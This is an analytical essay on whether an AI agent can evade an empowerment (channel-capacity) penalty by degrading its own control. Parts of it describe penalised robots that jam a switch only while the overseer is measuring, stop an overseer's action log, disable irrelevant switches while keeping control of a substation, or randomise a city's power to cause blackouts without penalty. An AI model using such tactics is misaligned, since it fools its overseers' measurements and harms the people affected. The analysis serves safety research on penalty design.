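# Can an agent evade an empowerment penalty by making its own control less reliable?

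## What empowerment is and how it would serve as a penalty

Empowerment is a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. It is the capacity, measured in bits, of the communication channel from the agent's available actions to the states of the world that follow them. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as something for robots and animals to maximise. Some AI safety researchers have since considered subtracting empowerment from an AI system's reward, so that the system has less reason to gather power. A fairly obvious weakness of this idea is that channel capacity depends on how reliably actions produce their effects, so an agent might lower it by making its own control less reliable. If the agent could do this and keep most of its ability to affect things, the penalty would not protect anyone.

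The reason to penalise empowerment is that power helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim for idealised agents in finite environments with certain symmetries: most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In Pac-Man, one of their examples, a player who walks into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state for good, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different outcomes. For most reward functions over these outcomes, including ones that look nothing like the game's real score, the best policy therefore avoids the ghost. The worry is that an agent would avoid being switched off for the same reason. The theorems cover only optimal policies, and Turner and his co-authors caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

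### Bits, channels and control

An *agent* is anything that takes actions. A *state* is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to states or actions, and which the agent's training or planning is meant to maximize.

The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity $X$ is the average surprise at learning its value:

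$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. The entropy of two outcomes with probabilities $e$ and $1-e$ is called the *binary entropy* and is usually written $h(e)$.

*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. For an action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows it,

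$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A),$$

which is the uncertainty about the next state before you learn the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If every action leads to the same mixture of outcomes, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Note that this quantity depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always presses the same button generates no mutual information at all, however well the other buttons work.

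*Channel capacity* removes that dependence. It is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input distribution can achieve. Engineers use it for noisy communication lines, where a sender picks a signal and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version. Klyubin and his co-authors treated an agent's actions as the signal and what the agent later senses as the thing received. With the later state in place of the sensor reading, the $n$-step empowerment of an agent in state $s$ is

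$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where $A$ now stands for a whole sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ for the state at the end of it. In this basic form the agent picks the whole sequence in advance (open-loop control) and does not adjust along the way.

In a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. The original paper describes an agent on an infinite grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In one step it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. In a maze, one-step empowerment drops to 1 bit in the most cramped cells, where the agent can only stay or go back. With noise, this formula doesn't hold in general, so researchers compute the maximum numerically, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

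The maximum in the definition is taken over everything the agent *could* do, regardless of what it usually does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, state that the calculation treats the choice of actions as unconstrained by any behavioural strategy. The action distribution that achieves the maximum generally differs from the one the agent follows. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the maximising distribution as a device for scoring a state, not as a model of anyone's behaviour. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of a footballer with the ball at their feet, who has a lot of potential control over where it goes next. The player still has that potential control in front of an open goal, even though they will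 only ever do one thing there.

This matters a good deal for evasion. An agent that starts behaving randomly, or that goes completely still, has exactly the empowerment it had before. To lower its true capacity it has to change the channel, meaning the probabilities with which each available action leads to each outcome. (Effective empowerment, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes as the mutual information without the maximum, is a different quantity, and there habits do count.)

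### From a drive to a penalty

Klyubin and colleagues developed empowerment as a general-purpose utility function, not as safety research. They wanted it to determine which situations an organism or robot should prefer when it had no particular task. They noticed that animals, people and states all seem to seek positions from which they could do many different things, and that a good Othello player, other things being equal, prefers the position with more available moves. They summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge and colleagues note that, for example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight. On this view, an agent with zero empowerment is effectively dead, because nothing it does makes any difference it can perceive.

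Empowerment rises when an agent picks up tools and falls when it gets stuck, so it seems a reasonable first guess at a measure of power. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests minimising it alongside the main task, under the heading "Penalize Influence". The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designers don't want it to cause damage, but they might also want it to avoid positions where it could easily do so. For instance, they might prefer that it never carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, whatever it plans to do with the water. Empowerment seems to track this potential for damage. An agent that cannot leave a small room has little empowerment, while an agent with the key has more because it can get out within a few steps and affect the world outside.

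Amodei and colleagues then wrote that the idea "as written would not quite work", because empowerment measures the precision of an agent's control more than the size of its impact. They gave one example in which empowerment is low but the impact is large, and another in which empowerment is high but the impact is small.

In the first example, an agent can press or not press a button that cuts electrical power to a million houses. It has two options, so it has at most one bit of empowerment. A button that switches a desk lamp also gives one bit. Changing the weight on the penalty will not make the power button's penalty larger than the lamp's, because the same weight applies to both.

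In the second case, someone in the environment writes down everything the agent does. The notes are part of the later state and identify the agent's actions perfectly, so empowerment is at its maximum even if the actions achieve nothing else. For an agent with four possible actions per step, that maximum is 20 bits over ten steps. Amodei and colleagues don't mention that a penalised agent could shed those 20 bits by getting the note-taker to stop. An overseer who keeps a log of the agent's actions is also a note-taker, at least if the log counts as part of the state.

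Their remaining objection concerns incentives. Suppose a robot can either break a vase or leave it intact, and that this choice adds up to one bit to its empowerment. Once the vase is broken, the robot loses the choice and the bit. A robot penalized for its empowerment at every step therefore does best to smash the vase early, so a penalty meant to discourage damage encourages it.

Amodei and colleagues were still impressed that so simple a formula could capture such a general notion of influence, and they left the search for better variants as an open problem. The idea came up again later in an informal online discussion among alignment researchers. The person who raised it thought, admittedly off the cuff, that minimising empowerment alongside an ordinary reward might steer an agent away from instrumental goals with large effects. One reply cited the 2016 paper. In another, the writer expected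 the penalty to interfere with the task, since a useful agent *should* have large effects on the parts of the world its task concerns, and proposed a "sparse" constraint that would minimise empowerment over most features of the future and leave the rest unconstrained.

Later criticisms are mostly about what empowerment measures. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that it is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the agent's actions. The choice of $n$ is also arbitrary, and the appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* contains a small environment in which the value depends on whether $n$ is even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers a slightly different penalty, on reductions in empowerment, and points out that it would miss some side effects because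 capacity depends on how many futures the agent can reliably reach, not on which ones.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) noted in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that the information-theoretic measure has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors then proved that a person can have more empowerment in an environment where they can attain none of their goals than in one where they can attain any of them. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under one arrangement, they can flip any of seven switches that have no bearing on the goals. They have eight distinguishable moves per step (seven flips, or nothing), hence $8^3 = 512$ distinguishable histories and 9 bits of empowerment, but they can attain none of their goals. Under the other arrangement, the useless switches are frozen and the person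 can attain whichever goal they like with certainty, but their empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. The example concerns a human whom a robot is supposed to assist, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI system, which could be harmless with 9 bits and able to do everything its designers fear with 3.7.

### The penalised objective

Written out, the proposal replaces the agent's reward $R(s)$ with

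$$R_\lambda(s) = R(s) - \lambda\,\mathfrak{E}_n(s).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent should be willing to give up to reduce its empowerment by one bit. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses an objective of the same form, but its penalty measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions.

For example, a delivery robot might have two ways of getting a parcel into a locked office. It can obtain the building's master key, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves it with 6 bits of empowerment. Or it can wait for a porter, which is slower and earns 0.9, but leaves it with 2 bits. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the plans score $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, so the robot waits for the porter, which is the intended effect.

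In another plan, the robot obtains the master key and then damages it, so that it opens any given lock only some of the time. This lowers the robot's capacity, which shrinks the penalty and raises its score. The penalty doesn't account for why the capacity fell or what the robot can still do with a key that usually works.

### A robot with one switch

The smallest model of this problem is a robot with a single switch. The robot can command "on" or "off". The switch ends up in the commanded position with probability $1-e$ and in the other position with probability $e$.

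Its empowerment follows from the formula for mutual information. Whichever command the robot gives, the remaining uncertainty about the switch is that of a coin with bias $e$, so $H(S'\mid A) = h(e)$ however often the robot uses each command. That leaves $H(S')$ to maximise. A thing with two positions can have at most 1 bit of entropy, and the switch reaches that limit if the robot gives the two commands equally often. Hence

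$$\mathfrak{E} = 1 - h(e).$$

A perfect switch has a capacity of 1 bit. An error rate of 1% reduces this to about 0.92 bits, 10% to 0.53, and 25% to 0.19. At $e = 0.5$ the command makes no difference and the capacity is zero. Above that, the capacity rises again, reaching 1 bit when the switch always does the opposite of the command, since the robot can then command the opposite of what it wants.

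The capacity depends only on $e$, so a robot that has commanded "on" every day for a year has the same capacity as one that tosses a coin each morning. The formula also ignores what the switch is connected to, which is the million-houses objection again in its simplest form.

### Capacity, measurement and influence

So far "empowerment" has meant the *true capacity*, computed from the probabilities that actually govern the switch. An overseer of a real system would not have those probabilities, only *measured empowerment*, the number computed with the overseer's own model or estimator. Salge and colleagues make a related distinction for an agent that calculates its own empowerment. If the agent's world model is poor, the result is skewed and only approximates the actual value. Wilson and colleagues call the two versions objective and subjective empowerment, and observe that researchers can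 usually obtain the true probabilities in small simulated worlds but not in large, complex ones. With a penalty, the measurement depends on the overseer's model instead of the agent's.

The two numbers can differ a lot even without any attempt to mislead. When Klyubin and colleagues added a pushable box to their grid, the agent's five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, because the agent could now control the box's final position as well as its own. When they left the box's position out of the sensor, the figure went back to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could push the box just as well as before.

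Measured empowerment also depends on what the measurer believes. Wilson and colleagues analyze a maze with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other, and a cue that reveals which is which. An agent that has not seen the cue cannot distinguish the consequences of going left from those of going right, so those two actions count as one, and its subjective empowerment is 1 bit. After it sees the cue, all three of its actions lead to different predicted observations, and its subjective empowerment rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, although the maze is the same. By the same reasoning, an overseer who did not know that the agent had seen the cue would still report 1 bit.

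The designer cares about the agent's *real influence*, which is how far it can shift the probabilities of outcomes, weighted by how much each outcome matters. For a single outcome, the natural measure is the *control gap*, the difference that the agent's choice of action makes to the outcome's probability, from 0 for no control to 1 for full control. The weighting makes control over the power grid count for more than equal control over the lamp.

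Because these three quantities are distinct, the question of whether an agent can evade the penalty by making its control less reliable has three parts: whether the true capacity falls, whether only the measurement falls, and whether the harm the agent could do also falls.

Suppose the one-switch robot starts with a perfect switch and cuts the wire. True capacity, measured empowerment and control gap all go to zero. This is *compliance*, even though the robot sabotaged itself to escape a penalty, because it lost influence along with the bits, and the designer wanted it to have less power. The broken vase is also a case of compliance, since the robot really has given up its control over the vase. The problem there is that giving up control was itself destructive.

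Suppose instead that the robot leaves the wire alone and gives its commands as usual, but jams the switch at random whenever the overseer is collecting data. The overseer sees no relation between commands and positions, estimates $e$ at 0.5 and reports zero bits. The switch works perfectly when the overseer isn't watching, so the true capacity is still 1 bit and the robot can do exactly what it could before. This is *evasion*, a lower estimate without a matching loss of influence.

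The intermediate cases, where the unreliability is real but partial, are hard to classify. If the robot openly and permanently loosens the switch until $e$ is 0.1, its true capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and a perfectly accurate overseer reports 0.53. It has escaped almost half of its penalty, although the switch still goes where the robot wants nine times in ten.

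## Adding noise to the actuators: what falls and what remains

When the robot loosens its switch, it adds noise between its commands and their effects. This changes the channel itself, so the true capacity falls, whereas issuing random commands would leave the capacity unchanged.

The overseer computes the robot's empowerment correctly here, so what matters is how much control the robot loses as its empowerment falls. Suppose that the robot can't tighten the switch again within the $n$ steps over which the overseer computes empowerment. Otherwise "tighten, then flip" would be one of its available sequences, and the capacity would come back. Suppose also that the robot can't predict the noise, since it could correct for noise it predicted.

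Changing the command from "off" to "on" raises the probability that the switch ends up "on" from $e$ to $1-e$, so the control gap is $1-2e$. The capacity is $1-h(e)$, as before.

| Error rate $e$ | Capacity (bits) | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At an error rate of 0.3, the robot avoids 88% of the penalty and keeps 40% of its control. At 0.4, it avoids 97% of the penalty and keeps 20% of its control.

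Noise also reduces capacity in less trivial worlds. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, computed exact capacities for a simulated agent that moves left or right around a ring, with moves that sometimes slip. Over two steps, the median empowerment was 1.34 bits at the lowest of three slip levels, 1.00 at the middle level and 0.73 at the highest. Tsiokos was studying how an agent gains control by learning a skill, but a penalised agent could do the reverse, lowering its empowerment by 45% by going from the lowest slip level to the highest. The calculation covers only capacity, so it doesn't show how much worse an agent that slips more would be at reaching a particular place on the ring.

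### Why the bits fall faster than the control

Write the error rate as $e = \tfrac12 - d$, so that $d$ is the switch's distance from uselessness. The control gap is $2d$, a straight line. The binary entropy $h$ has its peak at one half and is flat there, so moving a small distance away from the peak changes it only to second order:

$$1 - h\!\left(\tfrac12 - d\right) \approx \frac{2}{\ln 2}\,d^2 \approx 2.89\,d^2.$$

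Halving the control gap cuts the capacity to about a quarter. A switch that ends up in the chosen position 51% of the time has a control gap of 0.02 and a capacity of about 0.0003 bits.

The square arises because the average amount learned is the product of two factors, each proportional to $d$. Suppose an observer sees the position of a very unreliable switch and tries to work out the command. The first factor is how far the position shifts the observer's odds. The second is how much more often that shift points the right way than the wrong way. Control is proportional to $d$ itself, because it depends only on how much more often someone who wants the lights on gets them.

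A robot can also gain by adding noise to a reliable switch, because the first errors reduce capacity much faster than they reduce control. The slope of $h(e)$ is $\log_2\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is infinite at $e=0$. The first 1% of error removes 8% of the capacity and only 2% of the control gap. A robot penalized at any positive rate per bit should therefore add at least a little noise to a perfect switch, provided that the act of adding it does not itself lower the robot's reward.

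### How much noise a penalised robot would choose

The calculation below is a derivation from the standard formulas for entropy and capacity, not a published result about penalised agents. Let the robot receive a reward of $U$ if the switch ends up on, and nothing otherwise. It always commands "on", and it can set $e$ to whatever it likes at no cost. With penalty weight $\lambda$, its expected payoff is

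$$J(e) = U(1-e) - \lambda\bigl(1-h(e)\bigr).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-U + \lambda\log_2\frac{1-e}{e} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-e = \frac{1}{1+2^{-U/\lambda}}.$$

The payoff is concave in $e$, so this is the only maximum. Only the ratio of the stake to the penalty weight matters.

With $U=\lambda=1$, the best success probability is $2/3$, which gives a capacity of 0.082 bits and a payoff of $0.667-0.082=0.585$. A fully reliable switch earns $1-1=0$. A useless switch earns 0.5, since it lands on "on" half the time and incurs no penalty. So the robot deliberately makes its switch less reliable, but not useless.

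It's debatable whether this robot has really evaded the penalty. Its penalty has fallen by 92%, but its control gap has also fallen from 1 to $1/3$, and a designer might be fairly happy with that. The bigger problem arises when the stakes change and $\lambda$ doesn't.

| Stake $U/\lambda$ | Chosen success probability | Capacity (bits) | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.517 | 0.0009 | 0.035 |
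| 1 | 0.667 | 0.082 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.278 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.804 | 0.939 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

No finite $\lambda$ removes all of the robot's control, because $2^{-U/\lambda}$ is below 1 whenever $U$ is positive. For large $\lambda$, the remaining control gap is roughly $0.35\,U/\lambda$, so holding it to 1% requires a $\lambda$ about 35 times the stake $U$. The same $\lambda$ applies to tasks the designer wants done, so one with that stake would succeed 50.5% of the time.

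At the other end of the table, the stakes are high and the penalty has little effect. The penalty for a single switch is never more than $\lambda$, whatever the switch controls (as with the one-bit button), so a robot with ten times that much to gain keeps its switch almost perfectly reliable. These high-stakes cases tend to be the ones the designer was worried about in the first place.

The result gets worse for the designer when the robot has several switches. Capacity adds up across independent channels, so each switch has its own term in the payoff and its own optimum. Suppose one switch controls an electrical substation, with $U=10$, and nine others control desk lamps that the robot doesn't care about, with $U=0$. With $\lambda=1$, the robot jams all nine lamp switches and keeps the substation switch at 99.9% reliability. Its total capacity, which is the penalised quantity, falls by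 90%, from 10 bits to 0.99, while its control gap over the substation is still 0.998. This case is clearly evasion, because the robot has given up nothing important.

There could be very many bits like these. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that an environment can offer unbounded capacity over things that are worthless to every candidate goal. An agent in such an environment could show its overseer a large decline in empowerment without giving up any control it wanted to use.

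### Continuous actuators

Motors and steering don't have two positions, so the switch model may look too convenient. The standard continuous model adds bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise to the command. If the command's average squared strength is at most $P$ and the noise has variance $N$, the capacity in one dimension is

$$C = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right).$$

Doubling the noise's standard deviation multiplies $N$ by four. If the signal-to-noise ratio $P/N$ is high, the 1 inside the logarithm hardly matters, and the capacity drops by about $\tfrac12\log_2 4$, or one bit. The capacities of independent directions of movement add, so an arm that moves in three dimensions loses about three bits.

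For example, suppose a robot can push a crate 10 metres to the left or right, which gives $P=100$. With a noise standard deviation of 1 metre, its capacity is 3.33 bits. This falls to 2.35 bits at 2 metres, 1.43 at 4 metres and 0.68 at 8 metres. Suppose also that all that matters is whether the crate ends up left or right of its starting point, perhaps because there is a stairwell on one side. The control gap for that outcome is essentially 1 when the noise is 1 or 2 metres, 0.99 at 4 metres and 0.79 at 8 metres. Increasing the noise from 1 metre to 4 metres therefore removes more than half of the capacity but only about 1% of the control.

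Most of the lost bits were fine distinctions, such as whether the crate stops at 6 metres or 7. An agent often doesn't need that precision to cause a catastrophe. When the noise is much stronger than the signal, the continuous case behaves like the unreliable switch. Doubling the noise's standard deviation then cuts the capacity to about a quarter, but the remaining control only to about half.

The number of bits in the formula also depends on an assumption about noise, since $C$ goes to infinity as $N$ goes to zero. Salge and colleagues explain that a noiseless real number can carry unlimited information, and that a simulation with deterministic physics has no natural noise level, so the researcher has to supply one. They also need the limit on $P$, because an agent with unlimited strength could space its commands far enough apart to keep them distinguishable under any amount of noise.

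Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, ran into this problem when they designed a safety reward for drones and other mobile robots. They added Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to an otherwise deterministic system and obtained a capacity, in natural-log units, of

$$C = \max_{p(a)} h(S') - \ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right).$$

Here $h(S')$ is the continuous version of entropy, whose maximum is the logarithm of the volume that the robot can reach, and $e$ is the usual constant 2.718, not an error rate. A robot that can stop anywhere on a 10-metre track has 7.9 bits if $\varepsilon$ is 1 centimetre, 6.9 bits if it is 2 centimetres and 11.2 bits if it is 1 millimetre. (The formula only works for small $\varepsilon$. With enough noise it gives a negative capacity, which is impossible.)

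Daubt and Redder could drop the noise term because it is the same in every state and they only wanted to compare empowerment across states. A designer who uses empowerment as a penalty can't drop it if the agent can change the noise. If the overseer uses the hardware's actual noise, measured empowerment falls by one bit per dimension each time the agent doubles that noise. If the overseer instead assumes a fixed floor well above the actual noise, adding a little noise barely lowers measured empowerment, but the measurement then misses any control finer than the floor.

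Adding noise could also reverse which of two states has more empowerment when the robot's directions of movement differ in strength. In a simulated pendulum, Salge and colleagues found that raising the power limit could cause such a reversal. With little power, only the strongest direction counts, but with more, several moderately strong directions can add up to more than a single very strong one. Empowerment here depends on the ratio of power to noise, so adding the same noise in every direction has the same effect as cutting power. The penalty might then push the agent towards the state that had more empowerment before the agent added noise.

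### Random harm at zero empowerment

So far, more noise has meant less control, but it doesn't necessarily mean less effect. If the switch is connected to a city's power supply and $e$ is 0.5, the power is on or off at random every hour, whatever the robot commands. The robot's empowerment and control gap are both zero, but the city has no electricity half the time.

Both measures compare the robot's options with each other, whereas the city's residents would compare a world that contains the robot with one that doesn't. Tsiokos includes two small systems in which the state changes but the agent has no control. In one, the agent has only a single action, and its capacity is zero over one, two and three steps. In the other, an outside schedule determines the next state whatever the agent does, so the capacity is again zero. Tsiokos uses these systems as safeguards against mistaking motion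 for control. They also reveal a weakness in an empowerment penalty, which doesn't apply to motion the agent doesn't steer, however much of it there is.

An agent could exploit this. Suppose the city normally has power and the robot receives $U$ for a blackout. If it permanently disconnects itself from the switch, it incurs no penalty and receives nothing. If it makes the switch random, it also incurs no penalty, but it receives $U/2$ on average. If $U=\lambda$, a perfectly reliable switch leaves it with nothing after the penalty, so the penalised robot does better with a random switch than with either precise control or withdrawal. It does better still if it can weld the switch in the "off" position, receiving all of $U$ with zero bits of empowerment. The optimal-noise calculation ruled out welding by assuming that errors are equally likely in both directions, so it understated what the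 robot could gain.

The penalty does apply while the robot still has the choice. A robot that can either leave the power on or start the random switching has a capacity of $\log_2\frac54$, or about 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if its alternative were to cut the power for good. Random switching causes half the expected blackout but incurs only about a third of the penalty, and the penalty stops once the robot has destroyed its own ability to intervene. The incentive is the same as with the vase, except that here the damage continues.

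A robot with poor control may also cause accidents. Daubt and Redder trained simulated drones to fly past obstacles and gave some of them extra reward for keeping a large volume of space within reach. On 100 test maps, the drones with the most cautious setting succeeded 99% of the time, against 82% for drones without the extra reward. The experiment was preliminary, had no significance tests, and didn't penalise empowerment. But a penalty on reachable volume would push in the opposite direction, towards drones that are less able to avoid obstacles.

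### Small bit counts and unbounded stakes

With a fixed stake, the robot's expected influence falls to zero as its capacity does, though more slowly. If the possible stakes have no upper limit, its expected influence may not fall to zero. The relevant theorem comes from work on training language models.

Developers often train a language model to maximise a learned reward, and subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance with the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones:

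$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Keeping a model close to the original doesn't always limit how much it can exploit errors in the reward, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Let $Q$ be the distribution of rewards under the original model, and suppose it is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Then for any target $M$ and any budget $\epsilon > 0$, some distribution $P$ has mean reward above $M$ and $D(P\,\|\,Q)<\epsilon$.

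The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of rewards above it to $c/t$. Each of those rewards exceeds $t$, so the mean rises by about $c$ or more. The resulting KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{Q(X>t)}$. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. For instance, if $Q(X>t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=1$, the divergence is about 0.013 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) at a threshold of 1,000 and less than 0.00003 nats at a threshold of a million. The mean reward rises by at least about 1 in both cases, and a larger $c$ makes the gain as large as you like.

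Kwa and colleagues extended the result from reward distributions to language model policies. They also proved a converse for light tails, where bounding the KL divergence also bounds the mean reward, and any gain in mean reward goes to zero as the divergence does.

The theorem is about KL divergence, but part of it applies exactly to empowerment. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of each action's outcome distribution from the overall mixture of outcomes. By a standard inequality, a channel's capacity is at most the largest divergence of any action's outcome distribution from a single reference distribution, which can be chosen freely. Suppose an agent can either do nothing, in which case the harm follows a heavy-tailed distribution $Q$, or intervene, in which case it follows the distribution $P$ that Kwa and colleagues constructed. With $Q$ as the reference, the agent's capacity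 is below $\epsilon$, yet its choice can change the expected harm by an arbitrarily large amount. So an agent with almost no empowerment can have enormous expected influence just by making a very rare disaster somewhat less rare.

The analogy goes no further than that. The one-switch robot has only two outcomes, so their distribution can't have a heavy tail, and the theorem doesn't explain the table of capacity against control gap. The table's pattern arises because capacity falls roughly with the square of the control gap. The KL penalty also depends on how the trained model actually behaves compared with the original, while empowerment depends on what the agent could do and involves no original model. Finally, the high reward in the language-model case is spurious, so the model may be no more useful than before, whereas the influence in the two-option example is real.

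The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence than find a policy with almost no divergence, and they note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. No one has shown a trained agent learning to evade an empowerment penalty in the equivalent way.

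*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example that uses mutual information directly. A selector looks at $n$ random values. It picks the largest with a small probability, proportional to $1/\log n$, and otherwise picks at random. As $n$ grows, the mutual information between the values and the choice stays bounded, but if the values are heavy-tailed, the average chosen value grows without limit. For light-tailed values, the paper cites an earlier bound under which the gain is at most proportional to the square root of the mutual information, the same relationship as in the switch. The example is a parallel rather than a theorem about empowerment, because its information flows from the world to the choice, while empowerment measures the flow from the choice to the world.

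For the language-model case, Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the KL divergence with a *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare events more heavily. They prove that any fixed budget on this divergence limits the gain in expected reward for a broad family of heavy tails, whose probabilities fall like $\exp(-t^\theta)$ with $\theta$ below 1. That family excludes power laws like the $t^{-3}$ example. The new divergence also doesn't solve the problem of the lamps and the substation because, like the KL divergence, it contains no information about what each switch controls.

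## How much capacity an agent needs to keep its options

The robots in the examples above escaped most of their penalty because they wanted only one outcome, or control of only one switch out of ten. An agent that wants to stay able to reach many different goals can't do the same. If it is to bring about whichever of a thousand outcomes it later wants, its actions must carry enough bits to pick out one outcome from a thousand. Fano's inequality, a standard result from the 1950s, gives the minimum number of bits.

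### Fano's inequality

Suppose you guess an unknown value from a clue, and you are rarely wrong. Then the clue must have removed most of your uncertainty. To be exact, if there are $N$ possible values and you guess wrong with probability $e$, the average uncertainty that remains after you see the clue is at most

$$h(e) + e\log_2(N-1).$$

Weissman, Alkan and colleagues (2015), in *EE376A Information Theory Lecture 12*, prove this by splitting the remaining uncertainty into two parts. The first is whether your guess was right, which accounts for at most $h(e)$ bits. The second is which of the other $N-1$ values is the true one if your guess was wrong. This accounts for at most $\log_2(N-1)$ bits, but only a fraction $e$ of the time. Statisticians use the inequality to show that no algorithm can estimate something from too little data. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory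 Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* that a small error is possible only if the data remove almost all of the initial uncertainty.

The same reasoning limits an agent. Suppose it has $N$ disjoint goals, meaning that no outcome satisfies two of them, and that it reaches whichever goal it pursues with probability $p$. Now imagine that someone draws one of the goals at random and tells the agent, but not an observer. The agent pursues the goal. The observer looks at the outcome, guesses the goal that it satisfies, and is right at least a fraction $p$ of the time. By Fano's inequality, the outcome must carry a certain number of bits about the goal. The goal can affect the outcome only through the agent's actions, so the actions must carry at least as many, and capacity is the most that they can carry. Hence

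$$\mathfrak{E} \;\ge\; \log_2 N - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(N-1).$$

The argument guarantees this only when $p$ is at least $1/N$, the success rate of blind guessing. The random draw is only a device for the proof, since capacity depends on what the agent could do, not on how it got its goals.

| Goals $N$ | Attainment $p$ | Capacity needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.37 |
| 1,024 | 0.9 | 8.53 |
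| 1,024 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

The first row matches the one-switch robot with a 10% error rate, whose capacity is 0.531 bits. More generally, a channel whose errors are spread evenly over the $N-1$ wrong outcomes has exactly the capacity in the formula, so improving the bound requires further assumptions.

With many goals, noise helps the agent much less than it did with one switch. The bound is then roughly $p\log_2 N - h(p)$, so the required bits fall roughly in proportion to attainment. An agent with 1,024 goals that lets its attainment drop from 90% to 50% can reduce the bits it needs by about 53%, but it loses 44% of its attainment. The bottom row is more worrying, because an agent with a 10% chance of reaching any goal it chooses out of 1,024 does about a hundred times better than chance, yet it may need no more capacity than a single unreliable switch.

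How the agent fails also affects its capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals, each attained 90% of the time, in which every failure ends in a separate, recognisable state. Because an observer can always tell a failure from the other goal, the outcome carries 0.9 bits, rather than the 0.531 bits it would carry if each failure achieved the other goal. An empowerment penalty therefore favours failing by achieving the wrong goal over failing by visibly achieving nothing, which is presumably the opposite of what the designer would prefer.

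### The chain from attainment to capacity

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors proved a more general version of this argument. Their subject is human power, and they don't discuss penalising an AI system. But the inequality applies to any agent, so an AI system can take the human's place in it, with everyone else as part of the environment. Their theorem puts four quantities in order:

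$$\text{floor from attainment} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{directed information} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}.$$

The floor is Fano's bound, where $p$ is the average attainment over all goals, and it is set to zero when $p$ is below the chance rate. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the agent's goal and the sequence of states that follows, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching.

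*Directed information* handles agents that watch what happens and adjust. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, credit the present definition to James Massey, who in 1990 wrote the directed information from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$ as

$$I(X^n \to Y^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X^i; Y_i \mid Y^{i-1}).$$

Each term in the directed information measures how much you can learn about the next output from the inputs so far, given the outputs already seen. Ordinary mutual information would also count the outputs' influence on the inputs. For example, someone's daily notes on the weather share plenty of information with the weather without changing it. Massey showed that the maximum directed information limits how much anyone can send through a channel with feedback, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same step to get from goals to actions.

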